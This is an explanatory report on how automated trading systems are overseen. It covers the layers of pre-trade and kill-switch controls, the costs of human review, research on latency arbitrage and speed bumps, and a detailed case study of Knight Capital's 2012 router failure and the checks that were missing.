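# Efficiency and oversight in AI systems that make almost every decision: automated trading as the reference case

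## How an automated trading system decides, and where people can check it

In automated trading, computer programs called trading algorithms set some or all of the terms of each order to buy or sell securities, such as its timing, price or size. They do this either by rules that a programmer wrote or by machine learning, where the program's behaviour comes from patterns in data. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, wrote in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

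Firms automate trading because programs do it faster and more cheaply than people, but as a result nobody looks at most orders before they reach the market. When a system makes thousands of decisions a day, paying a person to check each one could cost more than the system earns. Other fields face this problem too, but trading firms have dealt with it for decades, and the public record of their mistakes is unusually full, covering losses, fines, new rules and repairs.

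Decision authority is the power to choose an action and have it take effect without anyone else's consent. Oversight is any arrangement by which people, or checks that people have set, can detect, prevent, stop or correct what a system does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight more narrowly in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), as at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In trading, that definition would leave out much of what protects the market, because the fastest checks are themselves programs.

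### The path of one sell order

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to sell 200,000 shares in a company at around €50 each. The order's notional value, the market value of the securities it covers, is €10 million. If the fund offered all the shares at once, other traders would see a large seller in a hurry, and the price would fall before the fund had sold much. So the fund sells in small pieces. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) traces how such orders travel, using data on 2.3 million orders that 961 institutions sent to one large US provider of algorithms between 2012 and 2016.

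The manager enters the order in the fund's order management system, which tracks holdings and cash, applies compliance rules and may combine the order with other managers' orders in the same share. The order then goes to an execution management system, where the fund's trader watches the market, chooses a broker's algorithm and sets its limits, such as no sale below €49 and never more than a tenth of the trading volume in the share. The broker receives one instruction, called the parent order. The algorithm splits it into child orders and sends these to exchanges and other trading venues, one after another or several at once.

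The average parent order in the US data covered $287,000 of stock, ran for 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, 38 of which led to a trade. If each child order in the example offers 400 shares, the fund needs 500 sales, and at that ratio the algorithm sends about 1,660 child orders to get them. The algorithm chooses each child order's price, size and venue, how long the offer stands and whether other traders can see it. Beason and Wahal found that even patiently priced child orders moved quoted prices by 0.84 basis points (hundredths of a percent) within ten seconds, and that orders affected prices whether or not they led to a trade.

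When the exchange matches a child order with a buyer, it reports the sale, or fill, to the broker. The report then goes to the fund's order management system, which allocates the sales to the right portfolios and updates the position, the record of what the fund still holds.

### Five places for a check

A person or an automatic check can act on this process before deployment, before each order, during trading, and after the trade, as well as at the level of the whole market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the EU's technical rules for all the checks inside trading firms, and a companion regulation covers the exchanges.

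Checking the system before deployment takes the least human effort per decision, because one authorisation covers every order until the next substantial update. The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of securities, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of venues. The weakness of this check is that the person authorising the release has seen how the algorithm behaves in a test market, but not in the market conditions it will later face.

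A pre-trade control is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the market. It may be a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning that the trader can override. If a typing slip turns the fund's €49 minimum into €4.90, a hard block on prices far from the market rejects the order. If a trader enters an order that is unusually large but within the limits, a soft block asks for confirmation. ESMA recommends that confirming should require an active step, such as typing the terms again. It does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can lift it alone, and traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. A firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

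When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, a limit on the size of each order can miss a fault. If the algorithm mistakenly sends the same 400-share order repeatedly, each copy passes a 1,000-share limit, and only a check on the running total would stop the sales at 200,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, to each child order and to the sum of the child orders. Several parties can also limit order size for different reasons. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry association, describes traders capping order size to match the risk they are willing to take, brokers capping what a customer may send, and exchanges capping what could distort prices in the product.

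People monitor the system during trading and can step in. The EU rules give this job both to the trader in charge of the algorithm and to a risk function that does not answer to that trader, and they require alerts within five seconds of the event. The strongest tool for stepping in is the kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. If the broker's staff see the algorithm selling at ten times the planned pace, they can use the switch to cancel the open child orders at every venue, but they cannot reverse the sale of the 120,000 shares that the fund has sold by then. FIA encourages firms to build kill switches but treats them as a last resort, and suggests that one may be redundant where trader, broker and exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That is true only if someone has set those controls well. The EU rules also require a system to switch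 off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

After the trade, the firm compares its own log with the exchange's. Many exchanges supply a near-immediate report of a participant's executions, which traders call a drop copy. If the algorithm's log shows 120,000 shares sold and the drop copy shows 160,000, the limits on single orders have missed an error. The comparison cannot undo the extra sales, but a firm that runs it continuously can stop the algorithm while it is still trading.

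The last place where people can check the system is the market as a whole. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when a price crosses a set threshold. The term also covers a rule that withdraws one system's autonomy when, for instance, its losses cross a threshold. If the fund's share falls by more than 5 percent, the exchange might pause trading in it for a few minutes, whoever caused the fall. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to have policies for suspending a member's access and cancelling trades. Pausing trading works even when nobody yet knows which algorithm is at fault, but it also stops traders who did nothing wrong.

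### Who holds which part of the authority

A firm can hand over some trading decisions to an automated system and keep others. The EU rules distinguish algorithms that choose what to buy or sell from algorithms that only carry out such a choice. The pension fund's algorithm is of the second kind. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, typically gives its system more authority than the pension fund does.

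| Part of the authority | Pension fund's sell order | Market maker's system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a trade | Portfolio manager | The system |
| Executing it | The algorithm | The system |
| Setting limits | Fund's trader; broker's risk staff | Firm's trading, risk and compliance staff |
| Changing the model | Broker's developers, with sign-off | Firm's developers, with sign-off |
| Stopping the system | Fund's trader, broker, exchange, automatic controls | Firm, exchange, automatic controls |

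The market maker's system makes and executes almost every individual decision. People decide only its design, its limits and whether to stop it. This division is not exact, because some models update themselves from live data. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reports in *AI in Trading* (2026) that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, but that their trading systems are not fully autonomous. Both statements can be true because people still control the limits and can intervene. This supervision does not mean that someone approves each trade.

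One of FMSB's illustrative cases describes a currency dealer's system in which language models turn news and central bank documents into numerical signals. Other models use the signals to predict prices and estimate the cost of trading. A further layer, which includes machine learning, sets the dealer's quotes and decides how to execute trades. Every order must then pass automatic limits on position, size and price. These limits are separate from the AI components, so a bad output from a model is checked against the same limits as a bad order from a person. The dealer keeps the language models several steps away from the order because of their latency, the delay between an event and the system's response. An AI agent, by contrast, is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out sequences of actions with tools. A trading agent could research a trade, choose it and place the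 order itself.

### Approval, monitoring and the arithmetic of review

Under human approval, a person must consent before an action takes effect. For example, the fund's trader has to click "send" before the parent order leaves the desk. Under human monitoring, the system acts alone while a person watches and can intervene, as when the broker's staff follow the child orders on a screen and pause the algorithm if something goes wrong. According to the software company Prove AI, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) uses the common names "human in the loop" for approval and "human on the loop" for monitoring.

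In practice, people use "human in the loop" loosely. Prove AI counts at least four arrangements called this, including some in which a person sees only the exceptions, a sample, or a summary after the fact. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes setups ranging from trivial monitoring to involved interaction. The share of items that a person actually reviewed, a measure Prove AI proposes, would be more informative than the label. Human approval also does not exempt a firm from the algorithmic trading rules. ESMA considers a trader who authorises orders before they go out to be engaged in algorithmic trading if a program determined any of the orders' terms.

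Reviewing every order soon becomes impractical. If a system sends 10,000 orders a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take about 83 hours. The firm would need ten people reviewing full-time for the eight and a half hours that a large European exchange is typically open. The price that made an order worth sending may also be gone after a 30-second review. Among the aggressively priced limit orders in Beason and Wahal's data that traded, half did so within about 0.12 seconds.

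The firm could have a person approve parent orders instead of child orders. If each parent order produces 126 child orders, the US average, then 10,000 child orders come from about 80 parent orders, which one person can review in 40 minutes. That reviewer could ask whether the fund means to sell 200,000 shares, but couldn't see that the algorithm is about to repeat a 400-share order endlessly. This approach wouldn't work for a market maker's system, because no person gives it a parent order to approve.

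Even with plenty of time, a person may decide badly. EDPS warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve the outcome, and cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Reading scans differs from approving orders, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the radiologists had only 50 images to review, compared with 10,000 orders.

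How much authority to give a system, and where to put the checks, depends on what happens when systems fail. Each case raises four questions. What did the organisation gain by letting the system act alone? How fast did the harm grow once something went wrong? Who could stop it, and did they find out in time? How much did the check cost, and how many trades did it delay or prevent, including on days when nothing was wrong?

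## What automated trading gains from speed, and who receives the gain

Automated trading benefits the firms that use it, and it may also benefit others if faster trading makes shares cheaper to trade or prices more accurate. Economists usually measure the cost of trading by the spread, the gap between the highest price any buyer offers for a share and the lowest price any seller asks. An investor who trades immediately pays a market maker about half the spread, measured from the midpoint between the two prices.

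### Automatic quotes in New York, 2003

Until early 2003, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) published its best prices by hand. Each stock had a specialist, a dealer responsible for its quote, and clerks typed in the changes all day, barely keeping up. If an electronic order changed the best price and nobody had typed it in after 30 seconds, software published it. The exchange then introduced autoquote, which published a new quote as soon as the list of waiting orders changed. Specialists still executed most trades by hand and could still publish their own quotes, so the exchange had mainly automated copying prices, which took little judgement.

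Autoquote helped trading algorithms by letting them see and respond to current prices. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used its staggered introduction as a natural experiment. The exchange introduced autoquote for six large, active stocks on 29 January 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on 27 May. Because some stocks had autoquote before others, the economists could separate its effect from market-wide changes. They followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. They could not see which orders came from algorithms, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded as a proxy. Message traffic in the most active fifth of stocks rose by about 50 percent as autoquote was introduced.

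Trading became cheaper in the largest fifth of stocks. The quoted half-spread fell by 0.50 basis points, and the effective half-spread, the distance between the midpoint and the price investors actually paid, fell by 0.17 basis points. The effective half-spread in large stocks averaged 3.67 basis points between 2001 and 2005. On a €10 million sale like the pension fund's, a saving of 0.17 basis points is €170. The best quotes also covered fewer shares than before, but Hendershott and colleagues calculated that even a large trader was very probably better off. They found no clear effect in the smallest stocks, perhaps because most of those switched on the same final day, leaving few others to compare them with.

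Prices also adjusted to news differently. Before autoquote, a quote often changed only after someone had traded against it. Afterwards, more of the movement in large stocks' prices came from quote changes without a trade, probably because algorithms updated their quotes before anyone could exploit the old ones. Hendershott and colleagues argue that more up-to-date quotes alone could not explain the narrower spreads, because removing out-of-date quotes from the data would normally make the measured effective spread wider.

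Investors shared the gain with the traders who supplied quotes. Suppose a market maker sells a share at €50.01 when the midpoint is €50.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is €50.006. The investor paid one cent above the midpoint, of which the market maker lost 0.6 cents to the price movement and kept 0.4. After autoquote, these losses fell by more than the spread did, so investors paid less and quote suppliers kept more. The specialists' share of trading in the largest stocks fell, which suggests that the extra revenue went to their competitors. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that the first good algorithms faced little competition because new ones took time to build.

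### How a fast trader picks off a stale quote

A market maker's quote is a promise to trade at a stated price until the market maker withdraws it. If news changes the share's value before then, the quote is stale, and somebody can profit from it. For example, if a market maker is offering 400 shares at €50.01 and news raises their value above that price, a trader who acts before the market maker withdraws the quote can buy them for less than they are worth. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

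1. The price of a stock index future jumps on another exchange. The share is now worth about €50.05.
2. The market maker's system and those of five rival firms receive the news at almost the same moment.
3. The market maker's system sends a cancellation. Each rival system sends an order to buy at €50.01, which expires if it cannot trade at once.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If a rival's order comes first, that firm buys 400 shares for four cents less than they are worth. It gains €16 and the market maker loses €16.
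5. The exchange tells the other firms that their orders failed, and tells the market maker that it was too late to cancel.

If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses this race five times out of six, at an average cost of about €13 per race. It has to recover the money from its other customers. If there is one such race for every hundred ordinary trades of 400 shares, the market maker needs about a thirtieth of a cent more per share. Every investor who trades with the market maker pays this, though the amount is too small for any one of them to notice.

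### The races in London

Ordinary market data include trades and quotes but not failed attempts, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the missing messages through the UK's financial regulator. Their data cover about 2.2 billion messages in the shares of the 350 largest UK companies, over 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel quotes at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first. The time window for a race averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

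The average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races the message that arrived second won, because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. All the races in a typical large stock took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22 percent of the value traded.

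The average race in these stocks was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They did about 80 percent of the trading against other people's quotes in races, but supplied only 42 percent of the quotes that other traders hit. On balance, a few very fast firms were taking money from slower ones. Four of the six mostly sniped, while the other two also supplied a good deal of liquidity, meaning quotes that others could trade against.

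To work out what this costs investors, Aquilina and colleagues assume that competition leaves market makers just breaking even:

*ordinary trades × half-spread = (races + trades with better-informed investors) × average loss*

If the races disappeared, the half-spread could shrink until the two sides balanced again. Race profits equaled 0.53 basis points of the value of all trading outside races, where investors paid an effective half-spread of about 3.2 basis points. The possible saving is therefore about 17 percent of the half-spread (0.53 divided by 3.2). On the pension fund's €10 million sale, a saving of 0.53 basis points would be €530.

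The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a race. With a window of 50 microseconds, the possible saving falls to 7 percent, and with a window of three milliseconds (thousandths of a second) it rises to 42 percent. Aquilina and colleagues also estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. This estimate is rougher because it scales up a few weeks of London data by trading volume without adjusting for differences between markets. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It measures the profit at stake in races rather than the loss to society, because most of a sniper's profit is another trader's loss. Society loses the money and talent that firms spend on winning, such as on microwave links and specialised hardware, plus any useful trades that wider spreads discourage.

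### When a delay costs the firm but not the public

The New York and London studies concern very different delays. The NYSE removed delays of up to 30 seconds, and investors in large stocks paid less to trade. In London, firms were competing over microseconds, and their speed seems to have made trading more expensive for others. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came early in the move to electronic markets, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

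More direct evidence comes from the microwave network between Chicago and New York, which gives a small number of traders a speed advantage. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, describes a study by Shkilko and Sokolov of periods when disruption to the network removed that advantage. Spreads narrowed during those periods, but they should have widened if the fastest traders' extra speed had been helping investors.

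An automatic oversight check takes time. If one firm adds a check that takes 10 microseconds, it will lose some races it would have won, and a rival will take the profit. The public loses almost nothing, since the price adjusts at most 10 microseconds later. If every firm adds the same 10 microseconds, their messages arrive in the same order as before. A firm can therefore fairly complain that the latency from pre-trade controls puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but that is a weak argument against requiring the controls of every firm.

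The argument does not cover every message. Market makers use speed to withdraw stale quotes, which lets them offer narrower spreads. A check that slowed cancellations but not snipers' orders would expose market makers to more losses, and investors would ultimately pay for them. Cancelling an offer also reduces what a faulty system can do, so there is less reason to delay it.

Human approval takes far longer than any of these checks. If a market maker needed 30 seconds of human review to change a quote, snipers could trade against its old price during that time. The market maker would have to quote a much wider spread or stop quoting.

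### Auctions at fixed intervals

Exchanges could also change their design to reduce the value of being first. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then match them at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation would only have to arrive before the interval ended. If it came too late, the five rivals would compete on price, bidding it up towards €50.05, the share's new value. A firm with a lead of 10 microseconds would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would make markets deeper and so less prone to small, sudden crashes.

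Taiwan provides a test in the opposite direction. Its stock exchange matched orders in auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with stocks in South Korea before and after the switch. Market makers in Taiwan began losing more to traders who acted on their quotes before they could update them, as the theory predicts. The part of the spread that covers market makers' other costs and profits shrank by less than these losses grew, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase was in frequently traded stocks, while in the least traded third the two effects cancelled out. Some measures of price accuracy improved and others got worse.

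Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch. The company, a large market maker, found that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and that spreads narrowed. Indriawan and colleagues' estimate of trading costs is more convincing, because the Korean comparison removes some of the pandemic's effect on both markets and because Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, both studies cover one change at one exchange, made as the pandemic began. Indriawan and colleagues got similar results using later months, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation.

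The result also makes it harder to generalize from New York, because trading in Taiwan's busiest stocks was cheaper when investors waited up to five seconds for a trade than after those waits ended. Waiting may raise trading costs little if market makers can correct their quotes before the wait ends. However, the spread does not measure the harm that waiting does to investors who need to trade at once.

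Exchanges have a reason to prefer continuous trading even if investors do not. They earn more when trading volume rises, and volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading, probably because of latency arbitrage. An exchange that introduced auctions alone could also lose customers to rivals that kept continuous trading. In 2021 the US exchange operator Cboe received permission to run batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

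### A deliberate delay

The Investors Exchange (IEX), a US stock exchange, instead delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, an arrangement traders call a speed bump. An equal delay for everyone would not change who wins each race, but IEX can immediately reprice waiting pegged orders, whose prices follow the best quotes in the wider market. If the market price rises, IEX can raise the price of a pegged sell order while the sniper's order is still in the delay.

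Competitors fought IEX's application to become a full exchange. The NYSE called IEX "unfair, complex and opaque", as CFA Institute's *IEX Exchange Application* (2015) recounts. Other opponents argued that IEX's 350-microsecond delay could make quotes stale, since a price might move before an investor's order arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved the application in June 2016. It considered a delay of under one millisecond too small to matter for fair access to prices, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Newest stock exchange looks to slow down high-speed traders*. Within a year the NYSE proposed the same delay for one of its own exchanges, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reported.

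IEX moved stocks onto its new exchange in alphabetical order, which allowed a comparison much like the one in New York. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average. But IEX handles only about 2 percent of US trading. Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude from the wider research that speed bumps help the exchange that adopts them, while their effect on the whole market remains uncertain. One theoretical model in their review predicts that snipers will move to exchanges without a delay and make trading more expensive there. But a French regulator's study of options trading found that spreads narrowed on both the exchange with the delay and its competitor, which had no delay.

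In a laboratory experiment by Khapko and Zoican, which Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe, participants invested 20 percent less in fast technology when a speed bump let market makers cancel orders without delay. When the delay applied to everyone, investment did not change. A check that every firm must run on its new orders more closely resembles the delay that applied to everyone, so it probably would not end the race for speed, but it also would not put any one firm at a disadvantage.

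### What machine learning and AI agents add

None of this shows that machine learning makes a system trade better. Much of the advantage in a race comes from cables, hardware and simple rules that run quickly. *Algorithmic Trading vs Human-Led Strategies* (2025), a synthesis of earlier research, reports that high-frequency algorithms earned more than human traders for the risk they took over very short periods. Over longer periods, the results depended on the market. Funds that followed systematic rules tended to limit their losses in recent downturns, while funds run on managers' judgement gained more in the recoveries.

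The synthesis is weak evidence about AI because it contains no new data and mainly compares algorithms with people, rather than algorithms with and without machine learning. It recommends combining algorithms and people, with people making the judgement when market conditions change, but it does not test that arrangement against full automation. A better test would run the same strategy with and without the AI component, in live trading and after costs. Higher returns in that test would show what the firm gained, but they would not show whether other investors paid less to trade.

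Language models are unlikely to beat competitors when microseconds matter, which is partly why the currency dealer in FMSB's example doesn't let them handle the order itself. An AI agent is more likely to improve trading by choosing better investments to hold for days or months. For those investments, price changes during a few minutes of human review would usually cost the firm little, although it would still have to pay the reviewer.

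## Knight Capital, 2012: a system that only people could stop

Knight Capital was one of the largest market makers in the United States. In 2011 and 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, much of it for retail brokers, the firms through which individuals invest. On 1 August 2012 one of its systems bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

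### Old code on one server

The system was an order router called SMARS. It received parent orders from other parts of Knight's platform, split them into child orders, and sent those out without anyone approving them. It accounted for about 1 percent or more of all US share trading.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part in the Retail Liquidity Program, a new NYSE scheme that offered individual investors slightly better prices. The exchange wanted to win back business from Knight and its rivals, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012).

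The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, to switch on the new function. Setting the flag to "yes" therefore switched on the retail programme on a server with the new code, but still switched on Power Peg on a server with only the old code.

Power Peg no longer worked properly. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code for use in another application, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move. If a customer's order for 100 shares now reached Power Peg, the router would buy the 100 shares and then keep buying.

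From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one, and no second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing software in stages normally limits the damage from a faulty update, but here the server without the update was the dangerous one. The retail programme didn't start until 1 August, so the first few days probably gave no sign of trouble.

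### The morning of 1 August

Some customers had sent orders for trading before the market's official opening. From about 8:01 a.m., these orders caused one of Knight's internal systems to send automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. Knight could have found the fault during that period of almost an hour and a half without losing anything.

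After the opening, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. That is about 19,000 trades per order, compared with 38 for the average parent order in Beason and Wahal's data. Another part of Knight's platform had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

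Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) reported in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* that some Knight employees and NYSE officials saw the strange orders within minutes and alerted Knight's managers. The firm still took more than half an hour to stop the program.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response to a fault that appears after a change. Customers' orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag triggered Power Peg on those seven servers too, so the attempted repair spread the fault from one server to all eight.

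Knight disabled the faulty program by 10:15, Fortune reported. By then Knight had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks, which were shares it owned but did not want. It had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, which were shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy back.

The positions were costly because Knight had moved prices against itself. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight then closed its positions at worse prices than it had opened them. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six securities, where prices had swung by at least 30 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* (2012). Knight turned to Goldman Sachs that same day to take over the positions,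 according to a person with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight Survives Another Day With Short-Term Financing* (2012).

Knight first put the loss at about $440 million. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012, gives a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million including legal and professional costs.

### The checks Knight did not have

Knight had controls against mistaken orders in the systems that fed SMARS, but they checked orders before the router split them. The 212 customer orders were small and genuine. A person approving each one, at 30 seconds apiece, would have taken an hour and three quarters and found nothing wrong. The fault was visible only in the orders that came out of the router. As an example of a suitable control, the SEC described comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If an order for 100 shares had gone in and the router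 had sent out orders for 10,000, a program making that comparison could have blocked the next order.

One control did apply to the child orders. It stopped the router from buying at more than 9.5 percent above the best offer, or selling at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, based on market prices when the parent order arrived. It would still have allowed any number of unwanted trades within those limits. It also did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the exchange's opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

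Knight also had a limit that could have stopped the losses almost at once if its systems had enforced it. When SMARS reported a trade that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, the shares went into a holding account called the 33 Account, whose total positions Knight had limited to $2 million. The unwanted shares began piling up there as soon as the fault started, but no program compared the account with its limit and blocked further orders, so SMARS kept trading. Knight had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure either.

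Knight relied on people watching a screen. Its main risk monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened. Senior staff watching at the opening saw a large position building up in the 33 Account. But PMON sent no alerts and did not show the limits, so the viewer had to remember them. When trading was heavy, the display fell behind and showed wrong figures. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists this reliance on human monitoring without automatic alerts among the failings that the SEC treated as violations.

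A second technician could have prevented the episode by checking that all eight servers had the new code. The SEC called this a "simple double-check". A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disconnected counter, and deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have made that test unnecessary.

Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning router, and SMARS had no automatic shutdown. Knight's obligation to keep trading may have been part of the difficulty. Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, notes that market makers have to stay open for business, while other fast traders can switch off at the first sign of trouble. But the obligation has an exception for major errors, and stopping would have been cheap. Knight's market-making division had revenue of $704 million in 2011, or about $2.8 million per trading day, and the fault cost that much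 every 16 seconds. Even a manager who had no idea what was wrong would have done better to close the entire division for the day.

### How soon a limit would have acted

The final positions add up to $6.65 billion, and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds. On average, then:

*$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second*

*$2 million limit ÷ $2.5 million per second ≈ 0.8 seconds*

If Knight had enforced the limit on the 33 Account, the router would have reached that limit in about one second. The table applies the same average pace to slower responses and spreads the $460 million loss evenly over the 45 minutes.

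| Router stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

If someone had noticed the problem and pressed a kill switch within five minutes, Knight would have lost about $400 million less, but still around 300 times as much as it would have lost with an automatic limit.

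These figures are rough, mainly because the positions did not grow at a steady pace. One server was at fault before the attempted repair, and all eight were afterward. The SEC does not give the time of the repair. If it came halfway through and positions then grew eight times as fast, the pace in the first half would have been about $550,000 a second, and the router would have reached the limit in just under four seconds. Even at a hundredth of the average pace, it would have reached the limit in less than a minute and a half.

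The average also uses net positions at the end, so it leaves out purchases and sales of the same stock that cancelled each other. The 33 Account may already have held some positions that morning, which would have brought the limit closer. But a limit that counts only completed trades acts slightly late, because orders already waiting at exchanges can still trade. The SEC criticised Knight's other position limits for ignoring such orders. The loss also would not have grown evenly, because the first few million dollars of trades, spread over many stocks, would hardly have moved prices. The table therefore probably overstates the cost of stopping early.

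### What Knight saved by leaving the checks out

The SEC found that Knight already used checks like the missing ones elsewhere in the firm. One trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit, and other groups had documented procedures for installing code. Knight therefore knew how to build these checks but had not applied them to one of its main routes to the market. The SEC did not estimate what they would have cost there or explain why Knight lacked them.

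Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems and one desk mistakenly kept using the test data to produce live quotes on the Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed that system to stop quoting after a trade and to operate only during market hours, and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Its compliance reviews likewise did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification required by SEC rules, believing that the controls complied.

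How much Knight saved by leaving out these checks can only be inferred. A second technician would have needed perhaps a few hours to check eight servers. Linking the account limit to the router would have taken programming, testing and some maintenance. If all the missing checks together had cost $1 million a year, they would have paid for themselves by preventing one such loss in 460 years.

Speed is a weak explanation for the missing safeguards. A check inside the router adds some latency to each order, but a second technician, an automatic alert or a shutdown procedure adds none. A program that totals positions alongside the router, and intervenes only when they pass a limit, need not delay ordinary orders either.

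Knight may have been in a hurry. The SEC approved the retail programme on 3 July, only four weeks before it began, and Knight Capital Group told its shareholders that the programme could take business away from the company. A rushed schedule could help explain why nobody checked the eighth server, but not why Power Peg had stayed on the servers for nine years or why the account limit had no effect.

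Knight also avoided false alarms, since an enforced limit of $2 million might sometimes have stopped a healthy router. The SEC's findings do not include how often the 33 Account went over its limit on ordinary days. But stopping the whole market-making division for ten minutes would have cost about $72,000 in revenue, at the 2011 rate, and this one failure cost more than 6,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out customers who might have left after repeated stoppages, though many left anyway once the failure became public.

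### What happened to the firm

Knight's shares lost 75 percent of their value in two days. The firm's market value fell from more than $1 billion before the failure to $253 million by the evening of 2 August, InvestmentNews reported. The broker Scottrade, which had been sending Knight 41 percent of its customers' market orders in NYSE securities, temporarily stopped doing so, and other large customers also sent orders elsewhere. Trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44 percent from July to August, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012).

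On 6 August a group of investors put $400 million into Knight in return for preferred stock that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares (Knight Capital Group, 2012). That is about $1.50 a share, when the market price had been $2.58 four days earlier. Judging by its market value, Knight had about 98 million shares at the time, so full conversion would leave the existing shareholders with little more than a quarter of the company. Knight remained independent until July 2013, when it combined with Getco, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings.

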